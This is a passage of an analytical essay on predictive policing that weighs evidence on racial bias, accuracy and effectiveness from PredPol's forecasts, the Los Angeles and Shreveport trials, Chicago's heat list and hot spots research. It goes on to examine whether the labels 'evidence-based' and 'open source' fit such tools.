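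It isn't clear whether uneven reporting raises or lowers crime forecasts for poorer, non-white neighbourhoods in American cities. Federal victim surveys, which The Markup cites, have repeatedly found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and that people earning $50,000 or more report crime less often than people earning $25,000 or less. That would inflate the forecasts for poorer, non-white neighbourhoods. But in a Cato Institute survey cited by Purves, 78 per cent of white Americans said they would "definitely" report a violent crime they witnessed, against 54 per cent of African Americans and 57 per cent of Hispanics. If that is right, forecasts may *underestimate* crime in Black neighbourhoods and leave them with too little protection. The federal surveys deserve more weight because they record what victims did, whereas people who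 say they would report a crime may not do so.

Purves concludes that the feedback objection is inconclusive because it is hard to establish that the data in any particular city is racially biased. This is still hard in 2026. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that uses crime records alone to compare an area's reports with those of similar areas and flag unusual differences, but the paper warns that an odd pattern does not prove that crimes are missing from the records.

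### Nearly six million forecasts

Until 2021 the public argument was mostly about what predictive policing software might do. Then reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unsecured server that held PredPol's forecasts. They analysed 5.9 million forecasts that the company had produced for 38 American police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021.

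The Markup explains in a separate article that its reporters divided each agency's territory into census block groups, which usually hold 600 to 3,000 people, and ranked them by number of forecasts. They compared the most-targeted 5 per cent with the territory as a whole. Black residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas in 25 of the 38 places, Latino residents did in 21, and low-income households did in 27. In 28 places, the least-targeted areas were whiter than average. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for the neighbourhood around Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

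The pattern is weaker across all block groups than at the extremes. The median correlation between an area's forecasts and its Black share of the population was 0.16, and for low-income households it was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The reporters pointed out that block groups are much bigger than PredPol's 500-foot boxes, which could hide some of the targeting. In about two-thirds of the areas they could examine more closely, the forecasts fell on the blocks with the most Black and Latino residents.

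This shows that PredPol's outputs were unequal in those years, but not whether the forecasts were wrong, because the reporters had no independent count of crime either. MacDonald replied that the software mirrored reported crime and directed officers to the people most at risk.

The analysis also does not show that officers acted on the forecasts. Eleven departments supplied arrest records, and arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Those areas had high arrest rates anyway, so the software seems to have mostly recommended places officers already visited. This weakens the claim that forecasts create new records, but it also gives departments little reason to call the software an improvement on what they did before. Most of the 13 departments that answered the reporters' questions said they no longer used it.

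Buena Vista shows how hard it is to separate the software from the policing around it. Elgin's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, said the algorithm used incidents at the complex as well as emergency calls. Some of these incidents were trespassing arrests of people the complex had banned. An officer arrested one of them, Jonathan King, in the car park in 2020, when he had come to bring money for his three children. Officers said they found a gun nearby, which King says wasn't his. His girlfriend, Brianna Hernandez, later received an eviction notice, which she blames on the arrest. The arrest coincided with a PredPol forecast, but Schuessler said other police programmes, not the software, had brought officers there. He still called the software "policing bias-by-proxy", and his department stopped using it.

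Even perfectly accurate forecasts might be unfair. Purves imagines a tool that predicts crime correctly and sends officers to Black neighbourhoods because crime is higher there. Innocent residents would put up with more police attention so that the whole city could be safer. Purves argues that even if these residents gain most when crime falls, the benefit helps justify the tool only if they have agreed to be protected in this way, just as a doctor can't justify risky surgery merely by saying that it would do the patient good. If he is right, PredPol's defence that it protected vulnerable neighbourhoods was incomplete without the residents' consent. In at least six of the cities, local advocates told The Markup they hadn't known that their police used the software.

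### The Los Angeles experiment

The best evidence on PredPol's side is a field experiment that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed for racial effects in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*. The Markup describes the paper as the work of PredPol's founders. Brantingham and his colleagues do not deny that American policing is racially uneven, and they accept that Lum and Isaac's loop could occur with drug arrests. They ask whether the software makes the unevenness worse when it uses crimes that the public reports.

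Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes to visit when they had time to spare. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, either the algorithm or a human analyst was randomly assigned to choose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

The racial make-up of the people arrested was much the same on days when the algorithm chose the boxes as on days when analysts did. The p-value for the comparison was 0.70 across whole divisions and 0.40 inside the boxes, so chance alone would often produce differences as large as those found. Total arrests did not rise in any division. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were about double those inside the analysts', but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and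 lower for the algorithm in the third, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent.

The Los Angeles trial by Brantingham and colleagues is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real officers carried the maps and chance decided whether the software or a human analyst had made them. It makes it unlikely that the software sharply changed whom the police arrested in these divisions. But the analysts worked from the same department's records, so the result would look the same if both methods were equally biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. Every division also got 20 boxes a day under either method, so the trial could not have detected software that moved patrols from a richer division to a poorer one. Their conclusion that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" is stronger than the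 trial supports, since failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

The researchers counted arrests, but not stops or searches. They thought it improbable that stops had risen while arrests stayed level, but had no data to rule it out. Stops are much of what residents complain about. In February 2019, a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a no-smoking area by a train station, at a time and place for which PredPol had forecast crime. The officer ran his name, found a warrant over an unpaid fine for fare evasion, and took him to jail for the night. Nobody outside the department knows whether the forecast influenced the stop. An experiment like this one would have counted Moses's arrest, but would have missed the stop if he had been let go.

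Brantingham and colleagues limit their optimism to tools of the same kind. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecasts discretionary offences or adds personal information. That concession covers Chicago's heat list and the four agencies that used PredPol to forecast drug crime.

### "The AI is just working with the data"

One of the police officers interviewed in Chicago defended the algorithm's objectivity by saying, "The AI is just working with the data." This is an accurate description of the software, and critics such as Lum and Isaac agree that the algorithm does what its designers built it to do. They say the problem is in the data. The officer treats police records as a list of crimes, while Lum and Isaac argue that the records result from a mixture of crime, police strategy and the public's trust in the police.

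The officer could have made a stronger argument. High-crime neighbourhoods have real victims, and many of them called the police themselves. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether a department would be negligent if it had accurate forecasts and ignored them for fear of bias. This is a serious question for a burglary forecast that uses residents' own reports, and calling the data racist doesn't answer it. A critic would need to show that the reports are misleading or argue, as Purves does, that residents should have a say in how the police respond to them.

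The last premise, that people with interests interpret the results, holds even if the data is perfect. A re-entry organiser told Ziosi and Pruss that AI is an "interpretive instrument", meaning that even a politically neutral system would have users with their own politics. People in Chicago put the same finding to rival uses, which supports this view. But the point applies to every statistic that people argue over, including the counterdata that activists collect about the police. It is therefore a good reason to distrust the word "objective", but not to single out algorithms.

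Ziosi and Pruss accuse the head of the re-entry organisation and another re-entry leader of "AI hype" because both judged every use of AI in criminal justice alike. The accusation is fair if the two leaders mean that all such software is racist. It is hard to see, for example, how the classifier that a Chicago research group trained on complaints about the police perpetuates the department's racism.

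The narrower claim that a forecast built on police records cannot be neutral is not hype, however, and the evidence supports it well for drug crime. Records of burglary and car theft depend more on who calls the police, and nobody has measured that well enough in any one city to say in which neighbourhoods the forecasts exaggerate crime.

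## "Technology isn't going to fix policing": the structural argument

Several of the people Ziosi and Pruss interviewed would object even to a burglary forecast with no racial error, built by measuring who calls the police and correcting the records street by street. They think the problems in heavily policed neighbourhoods began long before any officer arrived, so a better way of deciding where to send officers cannot end them.

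### Two cities

A re-entry organiser and the county commissioner both described Chicago as a "tale of two cities". The commissioner contrasted the wealthy North Side with the south and southwest, where "you can almost think that you're in a different city". The organiser guessed that people in the poor areas die 20 to 30 years younger. Interviewees attributed both these gaps and crime to segregation and a long lack of investment in Black and Latino areas. Results for America, a non-profit that promotes evidence-backed local programmes, gives much the same account of the South and West Sides.

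They argue from this history that segregation, disinvestment and criminal-legal policy produce the disparities, including the higher crime in poor areas and the barriers facing people with records. A forecasting tool changes where the police go or whom they watch, but it doesn't give anyone a job, a home or a clean record. They conclude that however good the forecast is, the causes will remain and continue to produce the crimes that the software forecasts.

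Some criminologists reject the first step of this argument, that crime has structural causes. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) reports that influential designers of the risk scores used by courts and prisons call it a myth that the "roots of crime are buried deep in structured inequality". They point out that antisocial attitudes predict re-arrest much better than poverty does. Barabas and colleagues reply, following the researchers Seth Prins and Adam Reich, that this confuses the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals. If every boy in a district goes to the same failing school and police later arrest a third of them, the school cannot explain which boys were arrested. A statistical model will drop the school as useless, even if the school is the reason the district has three times the arrests of the one next door.

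The reply is sound, but it shows only that a risk score cannot rule out structural causes. Showing that a particular cause matters requires other evidence. The reply does explain how a forecast can be accurate and still reveal little about why crime happens. The first version of Chicago's heat list, for example, used two counts of a person's links, through shared arrests, to people who had later died by homicide, and neither count measured schools, wages or housing.

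The interviewee who compared the criminal legal system to a hospital with only an emergency room was making the same point, since that hospital treats people only after they have been harmed. But the hospital's problem is that it lacks other departments. The town should build them, and it would be strange to close the emergency room first. The structural argument alone is therefore not a reason to reject forecasts. Critics would also have to argue that the tool takes money or attention from the remedies.

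The cost of the software alone is a weak argument against it. The federal grants for the heat list and its successor came to less than a fifth of what a single Chicago jobs programme, described below, passed to community organisations. Patrols cost far more than the forecasts that guide them. The attention such tools take up is harder to measure. Pennsylvania spent nearly ten years developing a sentencing tool to keep more people out of prison, and according to Inquest it had no effect on sentences.

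### A perfect forecast

A perfect crime forecast would give Chicago's police a list each morning of the day's crimes, with the address, hour and culprit of each, and would never be wrong about people of any race. It would have to list the crimes that will happen unless someone intervenes, because otherwise any listed burglary that the police prevented would make the forecast wrong.

A woman on a heavily patrolled block would gain a good deal from accurate predictions. An officer would be outside her building when someone would otherwise have broken in. Police would lose their excuse for stopping her son, whose name is not on the list. They would no longer circle the block because of old arrests, which would end the feedback loop between patrols and arrests. A resident might reasonably want these gains, which people who say that technology fixes nothing tend to overlook.

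Her side of the city would still fill most of the list, though. The man whom the officer turned away at her door would still have no work, and his name might be back on the list the following week. Her rent, her children's school and her life expectancy would not change. Perfect knowledge would not make the police respond equally either. According to the research behind the 2022 algorithm, police made fewer arrests per crime in poorer areas, counting only crimes already in their own log.

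She might also have a new complaint, since nobody could compile such a list without watching everyone. A real stop in California suggests that accuracy does not settle that complaint. Zachary Norris, a civil rights lawyer, was driving his family home from a hike when seven police cars pulled up behind him and officers approached with guns drawn. A plate reader had linked his car to an armed robbery suspect. According to The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms*, someone had swapped his number plate for another, so the reader may well have read it correctly. Norris, who called plate readers "just a different tool layered on to inequality", joined a campaign to ban them in Oakland because they make policing more invasive as well as because they make mistakes.

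### What the claim leaves open

People who say that technology won't fix policing often also say that the tools do harm and that police should be abolished. The three claims need separate evidence. A careful trial showing that a forecasting tool harms nobody wouldn't refute the structural claim, because a harmless tool can still leave the causes of the problem in place. Supporting abolition also requires believing that communities can and should manage without police. Someone could think that housing policy is the root of the problem and still want an officer to come when a neighbour fires a gun.

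The public-sector contractor comes close to this position, blaming structural causes but wanting to help people move away from dangerous places or reclaim them. That plan does not depend on the software being harmful or on getting rid of the police. The contractor called it "changing the individual", while the community group member who wanted to work on wealth and health spoke of "changing the conditions".

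Ziosi and Pruss count both plans as non-reformist reforms. That seems generous to the contractor, because when a family leaves a dangerous block, another family moves into the flat and the block is as dangerous as before. One of the researchers they interviewed similarly complained that community violence programmes "stop at the interpersonal level".

People can also accept that today's tools do serious harm while rejecting the structural argument. A reformer, for example, may think that better tools would largely remove that harm.

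### When the forecast comes with an offer of help

The second step of the argument assumes that a forecast leads to policing, but it could lead to a job or a counsellor instead. The Chicago Police Department presented its home visits partly as a way to connect people to social services. In an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, Christopher Mallette, who ran a violence-reduction group involved in the effort, said, "We want to show them the carrot and the stick". The stick was a warning that even a petty offence would bring the full force of the law. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, thought it unclear whether such a visit felt like help or punishment.

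In *Predictions put into practice*, RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied what police did with the list during its 2013 pilot, which covered 426 people. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 police districts and sat in on 48 presentations at which commanders accounted for their work. More than two-thirds of the presentations never mentioned the list. Headquarters had told commanders to tailor their response but gave them no practical direction, so most districts simply had officers make contact with the people named.

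In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people with someone from a non-profit that arranges services for former offenders, and formally offered help. These visits reached less than 5 per cent of those on the list, at most 21 people, and the researchers could not find out whether any of them received a service.

People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year than similar people who were not on it. Police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects. Homicides in the city fell after the pilot began, but the fall had started earlier. The people listed had already had a lot of contact with the police, averaging about 19 arrests each and 41 contact cards, which officers fill in after an encounter.

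Police attention put Robert McDaniel in danger. Officers kept coming to his home and to the shop where he worked, and neighbours decided that he was an informer. A visit from documentary makers added to the suspicion. He was shot twice, according to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*. One case can't show how often this happens, but an offer of counselling carries this risk only when the police deliver it.

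The heat list is poor evidence about forecasts tied to services, because the services barely existed. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) makes a better case for such forecasts. Its model uses Chicago police records to predict who will be shot in the next 18 months. It predicts victims rather than suspects because fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in the city led to an arrest, whereas Illinois requires medical staff to report gunshot wounds. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, almost 13 per cent were shot, 128 times the rate for the whole city. The forecasts did not overstate Black men's risk of being shot.

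Heller and colleagues want these scores to guide social services, and see legal and ethical barriers to police using them. They calculate that a service that halved those 500 people's risk of being shot would pay for itself if it cost up to $134,400 per person. But that would prevent about 32 people from being shot, out of roughly 4,000 shot in Chicago over the same length of time. The model also produces no score for people with little or no police record, who include about a quarter of the Black men shot and at least half of the victims in other groups. The researchers call such forecasts "by no means a permanent solution".

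A related model helped choose men for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), which offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men. Both the algorithm and human referrers found men in extreme danger, since the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men. The main outcome, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly. But among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent and victimisations by 43 per cent. The researchers had decided in advance to examine this group, which makes the result more credible, though it needs repeating.

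The gains in that group were largest among men whom the algorithm also scored as high-risk, so the software seems to have added something to the outreach workers' judgement. This is the best evidence against the strong form of the structural argument, which holds that a forecast can only move police around. READI also paid nearly $9 million in wages and stipends to participants and over $20 million to organisations in five neighbourhoods, according to Results for America. Still, any benefit came from the job and the therapy, and the forecast only helped decide who got them.

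Who holds the list also matters. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used school grades, attendance and reports of abuse to identify "at risk" pupils, and said that this found children who needed social services. Beverly Ledbetter, who had taught there for more than 30 years, told The Nation that such a child becomes "one of the first suspects" whenever something happens nearby. Inquest reports that in 2024 the US Department of Justice settled with the school district after finding that the programme discriminated against pupils with disabilities. Parents in Ramsey County, Minnesota, had feared the same outcome from a plan that officials also described as help.

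### Studying causes instead

Barabas and colleagues would use statistics to find out what makes people less likely to offend. They write about the risk scores that judges, probation officers and prisons use, but the proposal also applies to policing. Many older scores are based on age and criminal history, which nobody can change, so they can help a judge decide whom to keep locked up but not how to reduce that person's risk of offending.

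Adding factors that can change, such as attitudes or drug use, to a risk score does not solve the problem if the score relies on correlation. Suppose intensive policing in an area causes both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict re-arrest, and a prison may put people through a course to reduce their resentment. The re-arrests will continue because the policing that caused them has not changed.

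Barabas and colleagues suggest using machine learning to find promising factors and then testing them by experiment, the way medical researchers test drugs. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which low-risk offenders committed fewer new crimes under light supervision in the community than under intensive supervision. A risk score could not have produced that finding, because the finding is about what the justice system does to people.

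This answers part of the structural argument, since it uses the technology to study causes. However, some causes are much easier to test than others. A prison can randomly assign inmates to ten or twenty hours of therapy, but nobody can give a city a different history of segregation. If researchers trust only randomised experiments, they may go back to trying to change individuals, the narrow focus that Barabas and colleagues criticise.

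### Police at hot spots

The main objection to the structural argument is that policing can help residents before the causes of crime go away. If officers standing on the right corner prevent robberies, a tool that finds that corner is worth having. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls careful forecasting a "natural extension" of hot spots policing.

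The evidence for hot spots policing is substantial. In *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. The studies contained 78 tests comparing hot spots that got extra police work with others that got routine policing, and 62 showed noticeable reductions in crime or disorder. Crime did not generally move to nearby streets, which were more likely to improve than to get worse.

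The size of the effect depends on the measure. The review used Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the results. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The average effect was 0.132 overall and 0.109 in randomised trials. In a stricter review of 19 randomised experiments, it was about 0.05.

In 2020 Braga and Weisburd, in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime*, argued that *d* suits test scores better than counts of crimes. They used a ratio instead:

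(treated before × control after) ÷ (treated after × control before)

If robberies fall from 100 to 84 on the treated blocks and stay at 100 on the others, the ratio is 10,000 ÷ 8,400, or about 1.19, so the treated blocks had 16 per cent fewer robberies than expected. The average reduction for all crime in the reanalysis was also 16 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent by the old method. Braga led the original review, so the reanalysis is not an independent check, but its reasoning about counts is persuasive.

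Later trials have had mixed results. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarises one in which officers at hot spots were trained to treat people fairly and respectfully. The results suggest that combining hot spot policing with this training can reduce both arrests and crime, but not that it raises residents' wider confidence in the police. *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots* (Taylor, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 102 hot spots in two cities to standard patrol or to a programme in which police worked with residents on local problems. The trial found no main effect on crime, although it overlapped with the pandemic.

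Extra police at a hot spot probably reduce recorded crime there modestly, so the community worker who called it a "delusion" that anyone can scare people out of crimes of poverty went too far. But the trials of hot-spot patrols are evidence for patrols, not for forecasting software, because an ordinary crime map can find a hot spot. Forecasting software has been tested in its own trials.

A defender of the structural argument can accept the finding and ask how long the benefit lasts. The Campbell review suggests that patrols deter people, who see officers and expect to get caught, and that police work can remove opportunities for crime. If the benefit comes mostly from deterrence, a city must keep paying for the patrols, because the reasons for the crime are still there when the officers leave. The two studies that Ziosi and Pruss cite for fading effects are about risk scores in courts, so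 they are weak support for a claim about patrols. Braga and Weisburd acknowledge that a programme that works at a few chosen hot spots might not work as well at every hot spot in a city.

The trials count crimes but also leave out much of the harm policing can do, and only one of the 65 studies included a formal cost-benefit analysis. Koper et al., who surveyed residents in the same 102 hot spots, describe research on how such policing affects people's views as "very limited and inconclusive". One household may think a 16 per cent fall in robberies is worth a few more stops, while another whose son is stopped may not, and the averages don't measure either view.

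Part of the hot spots literature supports the structural view on a small scale. The Campbell review describes a badly lit corner with an abandoned building, where police keep arresting drug dealers and new ones keep arriving. It recommends changing the conditions at the corner. Braga and Weisburd cite a review of 34 studies of problem-oriented policing, which tries to change the conditions behind a local crime problem. On their preferred measure, it reduced crime by about 29 per cent. This is only loosely comparable with the 16 per cent figure because the studies differ, and Taylor and colleagues tested a programme of this kind and found no main effect. Local changes such as fixing a street lamp are also much smaller than undoing segregation.

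There is less evidence for non-police programmes than for patrols. READI is a single trial, though its researchers estimate benefits of between 4 and 18 times the cost, because shootings are so expensive. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Public Investments in Community Violence Intervention Contributed to Public Safety Gains* describes a March 2026 report that credited public investment in community violence programmes with safety gains in Chicago. The officials praising the report in that article included one from the county government that helps to fund the work, which makes the report weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

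Blattman, Green and Ortega tested the two approaches side by side in Bogotá. They randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, extra municipal services, both or neither. Security improved on the streets that got more attention from the state. But the extra policing seems to have pushed property crime onto nearby streets, contrary to the pattern in the Campbell review. Municipal services seemed to benefit nearby streets, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

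## "Evidence-based" and "open source": the co-option argument

Many trials support extra patrols at hot spots, but few have tested the software that police buy to find those spots. Supporters often still call the software evidence-based, and they also call it open source when its code is public. Some critics think the police benefit more from these labels than from the forecasts. They call this co-option, which means taking over a critic's demand, language or participation in a way that strengthens what the critic opposed.

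A critic who accuses someone of co-opting a label has to show that the label amounts to a promise, that the tool doesn't fulfil it, and that the label still brings in money or legitimacy. The label is accurate if the tool does what was promised, and a false label does little harm if nobody acts on it.

The Chicago interviews provide a name for this objection, "Co-opting evidence-based label", but no quotation from anyone who makes it. The tool Ziosi and Pruss asked about was an academic one, and neither label had yet led to a police contract for it. Tools that police have used provide better evidence.

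### What "evidence-based" promises

The term "evidence-based" comes from medicine, where it usually means that researchers compared patients who got a treatment with similar patients who didn't, and the treated patients did better. In policing, the equivalent studies compare places or people that get a new tactic with similar ones that get ordinary policing. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) keeps a public table of such studies, the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, which records how rigorous each study was and whether it found an effect.

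An accurate forecast isn't enough to meet this standard. Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated Chicago's heat list, note that better predictions may not reduce crime because the forecast may be too vague to act on, officers may ignore it, or their response may not work. Small gains can also sound large. If a method that used to find one future killer in every 100,000 people now finds six, its makers can advertise a 500 per cent improvement, but the police would still have to deal with 100,000 people to prevent six killings.

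In 2014 the National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, defined predictive policing as using information, mapping technology and "evidence-based intervention models" to reduce crime (quoted in Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024, *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*). Read strictly, this definition would exclude any programme that nobody had shown to work. The first published randomised trial of predictive policing came out that same year and found no benefit.

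### Shreveport's two kinds of map

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the experiment in 2012 with money from the institute. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated it for RAND, a research organisation, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

The department built a model that divided the city into squares 400 feet across. It used past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year to estimate each square's chance of at least one property crime in the next month. The map showed squares with a 40 to 60 per cent chance in orange and those above 60 per cent in red. Three districts received these maps, and three others with similar crime trends received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the experiment tested the forecast rather than the patrols.

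Property crime did not fall measurably more in the districts with forecasts, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the police did not carry out the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree tactics, and by the end officers were putting in over 60 per cent fewer hours a month than at the start.

The trial did find a reduction in two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander. Property crime there fell by 35 per cent a month relative to the comparison districts over the first four months, but the reduction disappeared as officer hours declined. Those two districts averaged about 2,000 officer hours each over the trial, against fewer than 1,200 in the third, which saw no significant change. The extra hours could explain the fall in crime as easily as the forecasts could.

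Officers in the two districts looked for people who were breaking minor ordinances or behaving suspiciously, stopped them and asked about property crime in the area. They searched people who had serious records or warrants. RAND lists better community relations among the programme's successes, but its main results measure crime and cost and don't show whether residents thought the stops were worthwhile.

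Hunt and colleagues described the forecasts as useful to officers "but not truly predictive". The highlighted squares hardly changed from month to month, so an ordinary crime map might have worked as well. The districts that used the forecasts did spend 6 to 10 per cent less than the others, which is a saving of $13,000 to $20,000 if both groups would otherwise have spent about the same.

CEBCP rates the study as rigorous on its *Micro Places* page and lists the result as "No evidence of an effect". It gives the same assessment of the evaluation of Chicago's heat list on its *Individuals* page.

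### When arrests count as accuracy

The heat list also shows how a tool can generate its own evidence. In *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil recalled her earlier complaint that the Chicago police had arrested scores of people on their lists and then cited the share of arrested people who were on the lists as a sign of accuracy. She had asked for "a slightly more scientific audit".

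In the RAND evaluation, Saunders and colleagues thought that some officers might be using the list to find suspects in shootings. If so, this would raise the arrest rate of people on the list even if their names had been picked at random, and the police could then present those arrests as proof that the list worked. Counting shooting victims instead avoids most of this problem, because being on the list doesn't determine whether a hospital treats someone for a gunshot wound.

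### Results that favour the software

The Los Angeles trial that compared PredPol's algorithm with human analysts gives supporters more favourable evidence. Mohler et al. (2015) reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, an estimate that depends on how long officers spent in the predicted boxes. Patrols that followed the analyst's predictions had no significant effect.

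PredPol could call itself "evidence-based" if the label requires only a randomised trial with a good result. But George Mohler, who worked on the trial, was one of the company's founders. Doctors count a drug company's own trial as evidence but still want someone else to repeat it, and the same caution applies here. Saunders and colleagues compared this trial with Shreveport's, considered the evidence mixed, and could not say which of the many differences between the two explained the results.

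Lee, Bradford and Posch reviewed 161 studies of place-based tools that combine several sources of data, such as crime reports, census figures and taxi journeys. Only six tested a tool on real streets, and three of those checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The other 155 used old records. Of the 134 that tested a prediction method on such records, 130 reported favourable results. The reviewers attribute much of this to publication bias, since researchers are less likely to write up a model that fails and journals are less likely to print it.

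Five of the six street studies reported some success, but the six are a mixed group. One, in Nashville, tested visible patrols in places with many traffic crashes and had no clear comparison group. Another, in Cardiff, combined hospital and police data to prevent violent injuries. A third, in Lowell, Massachusetts, ranked places by emergency calls and gathered officers' views of them, which is closer to ordinary hot-spot policing than to policing by algorithm. The two favourable studies closest to what American companies sell were in Indianapolis and Philadelphia.

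In Indianapolis, patrols had a significant effect on violence at places that researchers had chosen using overdoses and the estimated cost of crimes as well as police records, but not at conventional crime hot spots. The Philadelphia researchers compared three ways of using a forecast with normal policing, for property crime and violent crime separately. Only marked cars sent to areas where property crime was forecast appeared to help, with a 31 per cent reduction in that crime. Violent crime rose by 24 per cent where marked cars followed the forecasts, but there were too few incidents to draw a conclusion. A city could reasonably conclude that marked cars might reduce theft in the forecast squares, but the phrase "evidence-based" on a sales brochure suggests much more than that.

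The review left out tools that use only crime records, so the Los Angeles trial is not among the six. The review's conclusion that nobody can yet call such policing effective therefore applies to tools that use more than crime records, and not directly to PredPol.

### Plainfield, New Jersey

In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the reporters Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu independently checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, made for the police in Plainfield between February and December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime and a place. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of that type later reported to the police, a success rate of under half a per cent.

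The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) included only places that officers had not visited, because the company says that patrols deter crime at the places it flags. If an officer goes to a flagged place and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have scared a burglar away. An outsider can tell these apart only by knowing where officers went, from records that the company calls "dosage" data. Only Plainfield supplied enough. One other place sent two days' worth, and the rest said that they had no such data or that it wasn't public.

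The success rate of half a per cent doesn't mean the software did worse than a person would have, because burglaries are rare in any one box on any one day and a skilled analyst would also be wrong nearly every time. Victims don't report every crime, but even if they reported only a quarter, the true success rate would still be below 2 per cent.

This result is compatible with the one from Los Angeles. Suppose an analyst's boxes contained a crime 0.2 per cent of the time and the software's boxes 0.4 per cent of the time. The company could truthfully call its product twice as accurate as a human expert, but officers who followed it would still find no crime in 249 boxes out of 250. Accuracy also depends on the length of the forecast. Shreveport's red squares had more than a 60 per cent chance of a crime because each forecast covered a month. To judge a claim that a tool is accurate, a buyer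 needs to know the size of the boxes, the length of the forecast and what the tool was compared with.

The newest assessments are no more decisive. In July 2026, the R Street Institute, which is sympathetic to careful forecasting, judged the results for place-based tools to be mixed. At the 2024 National Academies workshop, about 15 years after predictive policing took off, a speaker still recommended randomised trials to find out whether the models work.

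Critics also had little evidence for their claims at first. Meijer and Wessels (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, found some studies in which crime fell, others with no effect, and "no empirical evidence at all for the claimed drawbacks". They thought both sides were relying on plausible arguments and anecdotes. Their finding predates The Markup's analysis of PredPol's forecasts by race, but it is a reason to hold critics to the same standard of evidence as supporters.

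### What the label brought in

Most forecasting tools, then, do not merit the label "evidence-based". The rest of the accusation, that the label brought them money or legitimacy anyway, is harder to show.

According to the R Street Institute, the National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop predictive policing models in 2009 and then backed projects in Chicago and Shreveport. Digital Trends' *Chicago hasn’t yet found an effective tech tool for cutting murder rate* puts one 2013 grant to the Chicago police at $2 million. But the National Institute of Justice also brought in RAND to find out whether the projects worked, and a funder that pays for a test that could embarrass it is not using evidence just for show. Awkwardly for Chicago, its police kept using a version of the list until late 2019, although RAND had published its results in 2016.

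A clearer case of borrowed legitimacy comes from Los Angeles, where the police ran Operation LASER, a programme that scored people and marked out zones for extra patrols, from 2011 to 2019. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against the programme, writes in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that the Vera Institute, a non-profit that works on criminal justice reform, promoted LASER when it began as a model for other police forces. When residents organised against the programme, the police cited Vera's support in their defence. If the coalition's account is right, the police answered questions about what the programme had done by citing praise given too early to be based on results.

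### Four things that can be open

"Open source" is more precise than "evidence-based". It means that anyone may read, change and reuse a program's code. People often hear it as a promise of general openness, but an outsider who wants to check a forecasting tool might need four different things.

| What is public | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Which inputs the software uses and how it combines them | Whether the police run the same version |
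| Input data | Gaps or skews in the records, and whether a fresh run gives the same forecasts | What officers do with the forecasts |
| Deployment records (forecasts and patrol logs) | How often forecasts come true, and whether patrols follow them | Why officials chose these crimes and this response |
| Decisions | Who bought the tool, for what purpose, and what would make them stop | Whether the forecasts are any good |

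One Chicago police officer told Ziosi and Pruss that "it being open source is a winner", and that the public could look at the data because there was "no secret sauce". He also said that AI could improve the force's "marketing ability to brand us as open". He did not expect to check the software himself and trusted the "smarter minds" who had built it to keep it accountable.

He had a point about the Chicago algorithm, because its code and crime data are public, and almost no company makes that much public. But until a police force deploys it, there are no patrol logs or purchasing decisions to inspect. If the department adopted the algorithm, it could call the tool open source and still keep those records to itself.

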